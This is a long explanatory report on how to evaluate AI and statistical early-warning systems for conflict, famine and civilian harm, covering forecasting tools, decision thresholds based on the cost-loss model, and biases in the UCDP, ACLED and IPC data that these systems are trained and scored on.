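# Evaluating AI systems for humanitarian early warning and civilian harm tracking in conflict

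## What these systems do and who acts on them

An early warning system uses data to identify where and when a specific harm, such as war, mass killing or famine, is likely. Governments, United Nations agencies and aid groups use these warnings to decide where to send money, food, staff or diplomats while there is still time to act. In civilian harm tracking, researchers find and record attacks that have killed or injured civilians, and map damage to the places where people live. Forecasters train their models on these records of attacks and deaths, then score their forecasts against the same kind of record.

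Organisations describe many of these tools as AI, a term that here covers anything from decades-old statistical methods to the language models behind chatbots. In several of the best-known products, people still do most of the work.

### Forecasts of violence

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts how many people will die in conflicts that involve a state. It uses data on past violence, socioeconomic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. According to PRIO, it issues forecasts every month for each of the next 36 months, by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, by squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. In late 2025, PRIO published central estimates for 2026 of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel and 4,300 in Sudan.

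Those figures are averages over many possible outcomes. Ten expected deaths may mean steady low-level violence, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of a massacre of a thousand people. This is why the forecasting contest described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked contributors to predict monthly deaths and state how uncertain their predictions were.

The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), which logs violent incidents around the world, forecasts events instead of deaths. Its Conflict Alert System (CAST) predicts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians each province and country will see in each of the next six four-week periods, and it updates the predictions every week. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the inputs include recent violence, the activity of armed groups, violence across the border, peace agreements, population and infant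 mortality. The model is a sequence of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It makes separate predictions for provinces, countries and the world, which ACLED then adjusts so that the provinces add up to their country. ACLED also uses the size of the model's past errors in each place to set a high and a low scenario around the forecast.

ConflictForecast reduces more than five million newspaper articles to 15 topics and calculates each topic's share of each country's news (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon 2024, *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*). A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees grown on random portions of the data, uses those shares and the history of violence to forecast 3 and 12 months ahead. For each country, it forecasts whether anyone will die in political violence, whether deaths will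 pass 0.5 per million inhabitants, and how intense the violence will be. The system does not try to predict whether one country will invade another.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project has a narrower target. Each year it ranks countries by the likelihood of a new intrastate mass killing, in which armed groups deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within 12 months because of the group those civilians belong to. *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* ranks Myanmar, Chad and Sudan highest for 2025–26. Ukraine, first on the VIEWS list for 2026, is not in the museum's top thirty. The lists do not contradict each other because they use different definitions. VIEWS counts battle deaths, most of which in Ukraine come from a war between two states, and the museum's definition excludes such deaths.

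Most readers of these forecasts are officials and analysts who consider them alongside other material. The UN's regional commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) worked with the VIEWS team to widen the model's coverage and can feed VIEWS data into internal risk dashboards. The British foreign ministry was the partner in the move to predicting deaths, according to the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation (OPSI). ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* presents the numbers as a complement to the qualitative assessments that UN bodies already make. In the United States, the Global Fragility Act of 2019 names the museum's ranking as an example of the indicators a president should use in choosing priority countries. In the Early Warning Project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*, the museum calls the results a starting point for discussion.

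### Famine warnings and the IPC scale

Hunger has something the conflict field lacks, a shared scale. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), analysts from governments, UN agencies and aid groups look together at food consumption, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths, and place households and areas in one of five phases:

1. Minimal: households can meet their food and other basic needs without unusual measures.
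2. Stressed: they have just enough food, but cannot afford some other essentials.
3. Crisis: they go short of food, or avoid doing so only by selling things they need to earn a living.
4. Emergency: large food gaps lead to very high malnutrition and to deaths.
5. Catastrophe, or famine: households have almost no food, and starvation and death are widespread.

An area enters a phase when at least a fifth of its people are in that phase or a worse one. Famine, the label for an area in Phase 5, also requires that about 30% of children be acutely malnourished and that two in every 10,000 people die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. "Catastrophe" is the Phase 5 label for households, so people can be in Phase 5 where there is no famine. When the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, relaunched its hunger map in April 2026, it reported that the number of people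 in Phase 5 had risen from 85,000 in 2019 to 1.4 million in 2025.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, estimates every month how many people will need food aid over the following eight months. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) explains how human analysts make the forecast. They first describe current conditions in an area, then set out assumptions about what will happen to households' income and food sources. They use these to work out how hungry households and whole communities will be, and they list events that could change this scenario, such as a failed rainy season. Donors use the forecast to plan shipments.

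WFP's HungerMap Live relies more heavily on models. The April 2026 version covers more than 50 countries and combines IPC data and the work of over 300 WFP analysts with climate, market and economic data. It uses predictive models, built with Google's support, to project food needs in 16 hunger hotspots. Its maps are public, but the readers who can act on them are governments and WFP field offices. Some countries also have their own systems. In Kenya, the University of California, Berkeley, and the country's drought authority developed a machine-learning tool that forecasts acute malnutrition inside the government's dashboard, according to *AI and Global Food Security*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

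### Finding and recording harm

After an attack, the evidence comes mainly from overhead images and online posts. Analysts at the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) compare high-resolution images taken before and after the fighting and grade the damage to each building. For its map of Gaza, UNOSAT (2025) compared images from 11 October 2025 with earlier ones going back to May 2023, and found about 81% of all structures damaged, 123,464 of them destroyed. To estimate the number of damaged homes, UNOSAT (2025) uses Palestinian census data on the housing units in each building. It counts all the units in a destroyed or severely damaged building as damaged, half of those in a moderately damaged one and a fifth of those in a possibly damaged one. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot* (2026), a June summary from the UN's humanitarian coordination office, still gave the 81% figure. The method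 can undercount damage because a building that has collapsed under an intact roof looks whole from above, as Dawn reported in 2023.

Automated mapping gives a quicker but coarser picture. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts with public images and data, explains one such tool in *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark*. The tool uses radar from the European Sentinel-1 satellite, which sends out microwave pulses and measures the echoes. For each spot on the map, the tool takes a year of echoes from before the war, finds the range that holds 99% of them, and flags the spot if later echoes keep falling outside that range. This is a statistical test and involves no training on labelled images from other cities. It misses damage to the sides of tall buildings, and new data arrive only once or twice a week. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*,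 found that free European satellite images of those areas are now also delayed by 24 hours.

Satellites cannot show who died. Researchers at Airwars, a British group, investigate this by hand. They check local-language media and social media every day for allegations of civilian casualties, collect and preserve all available information on each one, write an account of the incident and locate it as precisely as the evidence allows. Airwars' *Casualty Recording* lists 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths across 12 conflicts. Bellingcat has added a model at the start of a similar process. The model estimates the probability that each post it reads from the messaging service Telegram describes civilian harm, so that researchers can check the most likely posts first, according to *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm*, a summary of the method by the Mexican university UDLAP.

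The people who read these systems' output include relief planners, journalists and lawyers. Bellingcat's researchers built their Ukraine database to a standard that could in theory allow its use in court, and they tested the method in a mock hearing in 2021, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes*.

### One warning, from data to food

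In 2026 WFP used HungerMap Live to select the Somali district of Burhakaba for aid. The district is about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu, the capital. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story.

Early warning begins with raw data on rainfall, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition. FEWS NET's engineers use AI to clean and standardise incoming records, and a World Bank project uses language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger. A predictive model then combines the data series and estimates where conditions will worsen. In Somalia, WFP's analysts interpret the result, because the platform's data cannot replace assessment on the ground. FEWS NET is adding language models at this stage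 to search thousands of its old reports for links between causes of hunger. The alert appears as a place on a public map. In Somalia, people then decided which communities to help first and whether to send cash or treatment for malnutrition.

Some agencies want to shorten that last step. In anticipatory action, donors approve money in advance and release it when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold, or trigger. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as a way to automate such triggers so that the approved action starts at once. Nobody would then be able to catch a model error before the action began.

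The Burhakaba story is weak evidence that AI saved lives. It comes from WFP, gives no date for the alert and does not compare the response with what staff would have done without the map. Simon Renk, WFP's head of analysis in Somalia, said the agency knew of the danger beforehand, yet the same story describes clinics already full of dangerously malnourished children. The story also shows how little a good warning can do alone, since WFP could reach only one in ten Somalis in need and was $192 million short for the period to January 2027.

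### Older models and language models

Most of the forecasting tools described so far use methods older than today's chatbots. A random forest or a boosted-tree model takes a table of numbers for a place and a month and returns another number. ConflictForecast also uses an older method to process text. Its topic model groups words that tend to occur together and measures how common each group is, but it cannot answer questions or write sentences. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, so it can extract facts from a report, sort posts by meaning, or write a forecast and give reasons for it.

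Mueller and colleagues fit their topic model on news up to January 2010, then move forward a month at a time, adding only information a decision maker would have had by then. An evaluator can check each forecast against what happened next. A language model is harder to test on past events because its training text may already describe the outcomes.

### The words for judging a warning

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system assesses 1,000 cases, each covering one district for one month, and raises an alarm in 80.

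| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 hits | 50 false alarms |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 900 correct silences |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happens, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of real crises that the system flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The system is right in 930 of the 1,000 cases, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 950.

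Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If crises were ten times rarer, and the system still caught 60% of them and raised false alarms just as often in quiet cases, it would score 3 hits against about 52 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 5%. War and mass killing are similarly rare in most countries.

Onset is the start of violence or crisis where there was none before. Mueller and colleagues call predicting onset the hard problem, since countries with recent wars tend to return to war and a forecaster can do well by naming those countries. Predicting onset in other countries would help prevention most. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. It must be long enough for someone to act, so a three-month warning is little use for an aid shipment that takes four months.

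Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. According to The Wire, the Early Warning Project in December 2025 gave India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026, the fourth highest of 168 countries. Even for a country ranked that high, the most likely outcome by far was that no new mass killing would begin. India's case alone could not show whether 7.5% was the right figure. An evaluator would need many forecasts of that size and, if the forecasts were calibrated, should expect about three new mass killings for every forty.

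### Why the question is pressing now

In early 2025 the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which heavily disrupted FEWS NET. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) recounts that the network went offline, returned, and later stopped posting data on three countries for a time. WFP said in April 2026 that its data footprint had shrunk by a quarter in a year for lack of funds. Models are much cheaper than field staff, and Button reports that many people now ask whether AI could replace FEWS NET completely.

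FEWS NET says no. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but its staff give reasons an outsider can check. One is that a model trained on the past has no example of a new kind of shock, such as a war that cuts off exports from major producers of wheat and fertiliser. Another comes from the network's attempt to count cattle in East Africa by satellite. The images were taken at noon, when cattle stand under trees for shade, so analysts who relied on the images would have found none.

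The stronger reason for caution is that the models depend on data collected in the field. The first version of HungerMap Live, launched in 2020, already used AI to estimate hunger in countries without enough data. These models learn from surveys and field assessments made elsewhere or earlier, and evaluators need new surveys to check the estimates. If donors cut the surveys because a model seems to make them unnecessary, the estimates can become less accurate while the map looks as complete as before.

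## Choosing the decision and the errors it can bear

A warning system can be good enough for one decision and too unreliable for another. If a forecast gives a district a 15% chance of attack next month, an aid agency has reason to check its fuel supplies there, but hardly enough reason to tell 50,000 people to leave home. Before looking at any accuracy score, an evaluator needs to know who will act on the warning, what they will do, how long that will take and what harm a mistake would do.

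Disaster agencies already write some of these decisions down. Under OCHA's plan for typhoons in the Philippines, money goes out when a model gives more than a 50% chance that a storm will damage 80,000 houses in a given area, according to a review of conflict forecasting by the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022). Conflict researchers often set thresholds for other reasons. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) turns its forecasting model's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions at 6% because, at that threshold, the model predicts about as many conflicts as occurred in the last month of its training data. That threshold is sensible for drawing a map, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a false alarm.

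### Five decisions compared

The entries below are typical values, and any real case needs its own.

| Decision | Lead time needed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing funds early | Days for a storm, months for a drought | Money that another crisis needed | Help comes after families have gone hungry or sold their animals |
| Placing food stocks | Longer than a delivery takes, often one to four months | Transport, storage, spoiled or looted food | Weeks of waiting for food |
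| Telling people to shelter or flee | Minutes for an air raid, hours or days for an evacuation | Lost income, danger on the road, weariness with alerts | Deaths and injuries at once |
| Diplomatic pressure | Months to a year or more | Officials' time, and offence to the government concerned | The chance to prevent violence before it starts |
| Evidence for a court | None, since the event is over | A wrongful accusation, and doubt about the rest of the case | An attack goes unpunished |

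An accurate system can still be unsuitable if its warnings come too late. In 2008 the Red Cross office for West Africa bought relief supplies because a seasonal forecast pointed to heavy rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about 2 days instead of about 40, according to *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015). A warning ten days ahead would have shortened the 40-day wait by at most ten days. Had the floods not come, the office could have kept most of the goods for another year, which makes buying stocks one of the cheaper responses to a false alarm.

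Money is harder to get back, but waiting for certainty also does harm. In Somalia in 2011, the main aid appeal was only 47% funded during months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the famine declaration, donors had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the agencies had nearly doubled the request.

The people an evacuation order is meant to protect bear the harm from both false alarms and missed warnings. In 1995, Dutch authorities evacuated about 200,000 people from areas protected by dykes, but the dykes held.

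Diplomacy can tolerate the most false alarms. The Early Warning Project's *Ranking of All Countries* treats the top 30 as high risk, though for most of them the estimated risk is below India's 7.5%. Its *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025–26* suggests that readers ask, for example, whether these countries get enough attention and why the ranking differs from what experts expect. Asking these questions takes little effort. Public accusations or sanctions have more serious consequences and need stronger grounds.

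Courts need tools that find and record harm, not tools that forecast it. International criminal judges convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and one false record gives the defence a reason to attack the sound ones. The same tool can meet a much lower standard earlier in the work. When Bellingcat's model sorts Telegram posts for researchers, a false alarm takes someone a minute to read. A miss is worse, because nobody may ever read a post that the model ranks too low.

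### The threshold for acting

Weather forecasters turn such costs into a threshold with a standard method, the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, traces the method to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting, and L the loss if the event happens and nobody has acted. Let e be the share of that loss that acting averts, since aid seldom prevents all of it.

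An agency that does nothing expects to lose pL. An agency that acts pays C for certain, and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the action cannot prevent. Acting is the cheaper course when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

act when p > C/(eL).

Suppose cash grants before a drought cost $2 million, the drought would cause $10 million in losses, and the grants would avert half of those losses. The probability threshold for paying the grants is then 2/(0.5 × 10), or 40%. If the grants averted all the losses, the threshold would be 2/10, or 20%. A forecast of a 30% chance of drought would therefore justify the grants in the second case but not in the first. If the grants averted less than a fifth of the losses, the threshold would exceed 100%, and the agency should not pay for them even if the drought were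 certain.

The value of e depends on the action and on how well people carry it out. The FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,006 Ukrainians, who rated evacuation messages as much more effective when they included a clear plan. Sophisticated framing made little difference. These ratings do not show who would have left. If a plan does get more people out, it raises e, and the authorities can justify an evacuation at a lower probability.

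C also depends on who acts. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) applies similar reasoning to peacekeepers, whose deployment may cost one actor less than another. A system that publishes only alarms applies one threshold to everyone, whereas publishing a probability lets each reader apply their own. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which a forecaster who knew the true probability would minimize avoidable costs for every user, whatever their ratio of cost to loss.

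Real forecasts fall short of that. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes acting on a stated probability without checking its reliability as taking it "at face value". If droughts given a 40% chance happened only 25% of the time, the agency in the first example would spend $2 million to avert, on average, $1.25 million of losses.

When an alarm comes without a probability, precision takes the place of p. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a British trial in which flooding followed 9 of 36 rainfall advisories, a precision of 25%. That would pass the 20% threshold but fail the 40% one. The emergency services that received such alerts said that below 70%, the only feasible response was to raise awareness.

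### What the rule leaves out

A 70% threshold fits the formula only if acting costs 70% of the loss it would avert, which is unlikely for a cheap precaution. Blame may partly explain why the threshold is higher than the formula implies. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note that people hold officials responsible for acting in vain, and that many officials hesitate to act without complete certainty. The official takes the blame for acting in vain, while the people at risk bear the loss if no one acts.

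Acting on a false alarm can also bring extra costs, such as returning supplies to a warehouse. If F is this extra cost, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(eL + F). With F at $1 million, the threshold in the first example rises from 40% to 50%.

Lives are harder to enter in the formula, but an agency can run it backwards to find the value its decisions imply. If an agency spends $2 million on an action that would avert half the harm, when the probability of that harm is 10%, it values preventing all of the harm at $40 million or more. If it expects the harm to be 100 deaths and counts nothing else, it values each life at $400,000 or more. Officials may reject that figure, but stating it lets them argue about it openly.

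With a fixed budget, an agency must decide which worthwhile actions to fund first. The Red Cross pilots in Uganda and Togo had €100,000 and €50,000 to spend, so Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed dividing the money among forecasts in proportion to the chance of disaster, and dropping any forecast whose share was too small to pay for an action. An outside review of OCHA's drought trigger for Burkina Faso, UN OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022), raised a similar point. The country's aid plan was severely underfunded, and the reviewers asked what else the $15 million could have done. They also wanted more thought given to the harm a false alarm might do.

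Lost trust is the most commonly mentioned harm of false alarms, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) simulates a town that prepares less for floods after each false alarm. Even when precautions cost nothing, forecasters in the simulation do best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, because every false alarm makes the next real flood more damaging. That result follows from the assumption that false alarms wear down trust.

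Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, measured how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022 by tracking the movements of 17 million mobile devices. People moved quickly after the early alerts and much less after later ones. The response fell about as much where recent alerts had mostly been right as where many had been false, and it fell further where people had spent more time under alert. They estimate that 8 to 15% of the recorded civilian casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. In Ukraine, time under alert seems to have tired people whether or not an attack followed. False alarms still matter because they add to that time.

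### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a system watches 170 countries, and a new war or mass killing begins in two of them each year. It catches 80% of these onsets and raises a false alarm in 5% of the quiet countries. Those are good scores for such a hard task. In an average year it raises 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 true alarms and 0.05 × 168 = 8.4 false ones, so its precision is 1.6/10, or 16%.

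Better recall would hardly help, since a system that caught every onset would still have a precision of only 19%. To reach 40% precision with the same recall, the system would have to raise false alarms in no more than about 1.4% of quiet countries.

VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that predicted almost 90% of civil war outbreaks a year ahead but raised false alarms in 20% of cases without an outbreak. Outbreaks made up roughly 2% of cases, so about one alarm in twelve was correct.

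A precision of 16% would be enough for diplomatic pressure, at least in its quiet forms. Suppose a $200,000 mission could avert only 1% of the expected harm from a war that would cost $1 billion. Its threshold is 2%, and ten countries a year is a manageable list. A small stock of nonperishable goods, placed where it could serve several of the ten, might also be justified. The cash grants would not be, since 16% is below both of their thresholds. An alarm for a whole country and year is too coarse to help people decide when to shelter or which road to take, and it would be no use to a court.

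In 2022, the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data similarly found no conflict model good enough to use for releasing early funding, because the models were poor at predicting the onset of conflict and a forecast of deaths did not show how many people would need aid.

The case for acting on weak warnings is that the losses from conflict are so large. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) models a decision maker who chooses how many interventions to fund to minimize the combined cost of conflict and prevention. According to Rauh's summary, prevention saves more than $1 trillion even when interventions are relatively ineffective, though this estimate comes from a simplified model and depends on the assumed costs. According to VoxEU, the officials who would have to fund the interventions have an "extremely limited" appetite for false alarms.

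Some false alarms may also be less wasteful than they look. *The Currents of Conflict* kept predicting violence in north-eastern Nigeria as Boko Haram retreated in 2015, and scored those predictions as errors. But the long-term danger remained, so resources sent there might not have been wasted.

### An "Emergency" trigger in Somalia

A trigger also depends on who supplies its forecast. The Somali Red Crescent's drought plan releases money when a rainfall index and FEWS NET's hunger projections both cross set levels. The plan was triggered in January 2025, just as the US funding freeze took FEWS NET offline. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* describes how the partners then had to consider whether IPC projections could replace FEWS NET's. The substitution looks easy because both sources use the same five phases.

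Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, compared FEWS NET and the IPC across Somalia's districts from 2017 to 2025. Their average phase for current conditions was almost identical, at 2.26 for FEWS NET and 2.28 for the IPC, but their projections of severe hunger differed widely. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 (Emergency) or worse in 20–30% of months, and the IPC in only 0–10%. If a simple rule had released funds at Phase 4, its condition would have been met at least twice as often in those districts with FEWS NET projections as with the IPC's. A Red Cross plan in Zimbabwe uses a similar rule, with a Phase 4 projection from FEWS NET as its second trigger after a forecast of El Niño conditions.

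These shares don't measure how often a plan would pay out, because Seyffer and colleagues did not simulate a trigger, and one drought can keep a district in Phase 4 for many months but release the money only once. The FEWS NET projections also looked further ahead, typically four to eight months, compared with two to five for most IPC projections. The IPC series has no data from June 2021 to July 2022, which fell within a long drought, and this may account for some of the difference. Still, the difference is large enough that a plan designed on FEWS NET and run on the IPC would probably pay out less often, even though nobody had decided to be more cautious about releasing money.

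A trigger that fires more often is not necessarily better. Both sources matched the later assessment in under two-thirds of cases, and when either one projected Phase 4, the later assessment found a lower phase more often than Phase 4. An action that needs better than even odds should not depend on that projection alone. Before changing sources, an agency would have to test the trigger on the new source's data for past years and reset it so that it fires at a rate the agency can afford and its precision exceeds the threshold for the action.

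## Checking the records a system is trained and tested on

Testing a trigger on past years only works if the records from those years are sound. Nobody has a complete list of who died in a war or who went hungry, so evaluators use counts that researchers took from reports and hunger phases that analysts agreed on in meetings. A system trained on these records learns to predict what people will report, and if the scoring data have the same gaps, it will score better by repeating them. ACLED, for example, trains CAST largely on its own past event counts and then scores it on its own later ones.

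If attacks are reported only where mobile phones work, a model trained on those reports will learn to associate mobile coverage with violence, and testing it on later reports will seem to confirm the link. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute about this problem in Africa in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*. Two researchers linked mobile coverage to more violence, and a third replied that phones might only make violence easier to report. The first two then ran the kind of checks that few forecasting systems have undergone, and found that the link held when they looked only at deadlier attacks and when they assumed that up to a quarter of the events in areas without coverage were missing.

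### What UCDP and ACLED count

VIEWS takes its death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group at Uppsala University. People at both UCDP and ACLED read the reports and decide what to enter.

The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines three types of incident: fighting that involves a state, fighting between other organised groups, and deliberate attacks on civilians. An attack on civilians counts only if a government or a named group carried it out, and killings in custody do not count. Civilians also die in the other two types, for example in imprecise shelling, so anyone measuring civilian harm has to add up the civilian deaths across all three.

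| | UCDP | ACLED |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a record | Armed force by an organised group that kills at least one person | A battle, explosion, attack on civilians, riot, protest or other political development, with or without deaths |
| Yearly minimum | 25 deaths in at least one calendar year for each pair of opponents, or for each group that attacks civilians | None |
| Death figures | Low, best and high | The number reported |
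| Updates | Provisional data monthly, final data yearly | Weekly, with later additions and corrections |

Datasets can differ widely in how many civilian deaths they record. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 and UCDP recorded 28. UCDP recorded more violent deaths overall but classified almost none of the victims as civilians. Its 28 civilian deaths were about 0.15% of all the violent deaths it recorded there, which implies a total near 19,000, more than twice ACLED's. A model of danger to civilians would rank Mexico very differently depending on which dataset it was trained on.

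ACLED and UCDP each have a stake in the argument over whose data are better. When ACLED's researchers compared four datasets, they used their own as the baseline. Öberg, who directs UCDP, criticises that choice in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025) because nobody had shown that ACLED's data were close to the truth. In *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz attribute most of the differences between the datasets to detailed coding rules, standards for trusting a source and misrepresentation of UCDP's data. If they are right, an evaluator cannot make the datasets match just by applying UCDP's 25-death minimum to ACLED.

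UCDP gives every event a point on the map and a code for how precise that point is. If a report names only a province, UCDP uses a point that stands for the whole province, typically its centre. If a report gives one death toll for several towns, the software divides the deaths between them as evenly as possible. A model that uses a grid of 55-kilometre squares could therefore learn to expect violence at the centre of a province even if none took place there.

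### How uncertain the death counts are

UCDP's low figure for deaths in an event is the most cautious estimate in its sources, its best figure is the most reliable, and its high figure is the highest that UCDP finds credible. These figures do not give a margin of error. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) found in *The underreported death toll of wars* that all three were the same in 76% of events, because the coders had only one estimate from a source they trusted. Coders also turn vague words into numbers, recording "many" dead as 3 and "dozens" as 24.

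To better estimate the uncertainty, Vesco and colleagues surveyed 13 of the coders in May and June 2023, after a workshop. For a list of recorded death counts from 0 to 100,000, the coders estimated how likely the true number was to fall in each of several ranges. They did this for each type of violence and for countries with good and poor information. For an event recorded with 13 deaths, one coder gave a 64% chance that the true number was exactly 13 and a 19% chance that it was between 14 and 24. The researchers fitted a skewed curve to the answers, with extra weight on the recorded number, so that they could estimate a range for any count.

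According to the fitted curve, small events are the most undercounted. The average estimate is about two deaths when one is recorded and about 130 when 100 are recorded. It equals the recorded number at around 23,000 deaths and falls below it for larger counts. A forecast of 130 deaths would therefore lose points if UCDP later recorded 100, even though UCDP's coders would expect the true number to be about 130.

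Vesco and colleagues then drew a possible death toll for every event in fighting that involved the state in Syria and Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, and added up the tolls for each country. They repeated this 1,000 times. Syria's average total was almost 60% above UCDP's. Ethiopia's was close to UCDP's, but there was about a 10% chance that the recorded total was at least 10,000 deaths too low, and a similar chance that it was at least 10,000 too high. A single Ethiopian event accounts for 75,340 deaths, so an error in that figure would shift the country's total.

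These numbers reflect the beliefs of 13 people in one organisation. The simulation also draws each event's toll separately, so errors in thousands of small Syrian events largely cancel out. If censorship biases many of the reports in the same direction, the true range is wider.

The method also leaves out events that nobody reported. One comparison in Afghanistan, reviewed by Vesco and colleagues, found that only 53% of events appeared in both UCDP's data and US military records. Another found that international news had covered 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks there in 2008. Statisticians can sometimes estimate unrecorded deaths by comparing several lists of victims, but few wars have such lists. UCDP considers it impossible to know how many events are missing in countries at war, though it is confident that few or none are missing in countries such as Norway.

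### Reports that arrive late

The newest data are the least complete. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks. But for the week of 17 June 2024, ACLED had 445 events at the end of June and 870 by late December. Anyone relying on the June count would have missed about half of these events, and a model could have treated the missing records as a lull in violence.

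Deadlier events and events in democracies appear in the data sooner. After adjustment for differences between countries, battles and attacks on civilians were the slowest to appear, and protests the fastest. The newest figures are therefore least complete for the violence that matters most for protection. Delays also vary by country, so one correction for all of Africa would not work. In Sudan most reports came in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon the chance that a missing event would appear peaked around week 13.

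Conflict datasets sometimes add old events in bulk. On 28 January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 old events in South Sudan from one source, more than twice its count there for all of 2023. Razakason and colleagues point out that delays hardly matter for studies of the distant past, because those records have had time to fill up. But a backtest that uses the full record gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

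UCDP's provisional monthly file includes events that do not yet meet all of its rules but probably will. The *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) lists the labels for doubtful entries, such as "Check Deaths" for a death toll that UCDP may revise. Some events in the monthly file never reach the annual dataset, and the annual dataset includes some events that were never in the monthly file.

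### A hunger phase is a judgement

The analysts who assign IPC phases usually meet two to four times a year in each country. They start from household surveys of what people ate, how often they went hungry, and whether they skipped meals or sold possessions to cope. These indicators often point to different phases for the same place. The analysts consider them alongside prices, conflict and natural hazards, then agree on a phase for the area and the number of people in each phase. They meet in private, and many donors suspect that they inflate the figures to attract money.

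A 2025 study in the journal *Nature Food* suggests the opposite. The IPC asked the researchers for an evaluation in 2021, according to the University of Illinois. The manuscript, *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, by Hope Michelson, Kathy Baylis, Erin Lentz and Chungmann Kim, first examines areas near the 20% threshold for Phase 3, the level that calls for urgent action. If analysts ignored the threshold, the number of areas at each step of five percentage points should change smoothly. In 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, the researchers found 46% more areas at 15% than a smooth curve predicts, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%.

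The researchers also had the survey indicators for 1,849 of the assessments. In these, analysts put 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse, whereas a simple average of the indicators gives 293.1 million. The difference is 66.2 million, more than a fifth of the higher figure, and most of it comes from areas far from the threshold. Using whichever indicator looked worst gives 488.2 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

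The main disagreement is over whether the average or the analysts' judgment is closer to the truth. The IPC has good reason to train analysts not to average, since eating wild foods, for example, is normal for well-fed families in some places and a sign of desperation in others. Analysts may also have allowed for food aid on its way. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, and the results were weak. But the shortfall appeared in 25 of 27 country rounds, remained when the researchers dropped any one indicator, and grew when the indicators disagreed. In an interview with UC Santa Barbara, Baylis suggested that committees fear accusations of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount".

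The cluster of areas at 15% is a stronger finding than the 66.2 million figure, because it does not depend on the average being right. The researchers found no undercount for Phase 4 and above, so this problem is less of a risk for a system that predicts emergencies than for one that predicts crises.

The cluster at 15% can distort a model's score. In an invented example, a model raises 100 alarms for Phase 3. Analysts later confirm 60, and 20 of the other 40 are in areas they put at 15%. An excess of 46% means that nearly a third of the areas at 15% do not fit the smooth curve. If a third of those 20 areas were really in crisis, the model's precision would be about 67%, not 60%. A model that had learned to copy the analysts' caution would score better but warn fewer people who needed help.

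### When missing data looks like peace or plenty

A month may have no entries in a conflict dataset because it was peaceful, because the phones were cut off, or because no reporter could reach the area. Software that adds up the entries records zero in all three cases.

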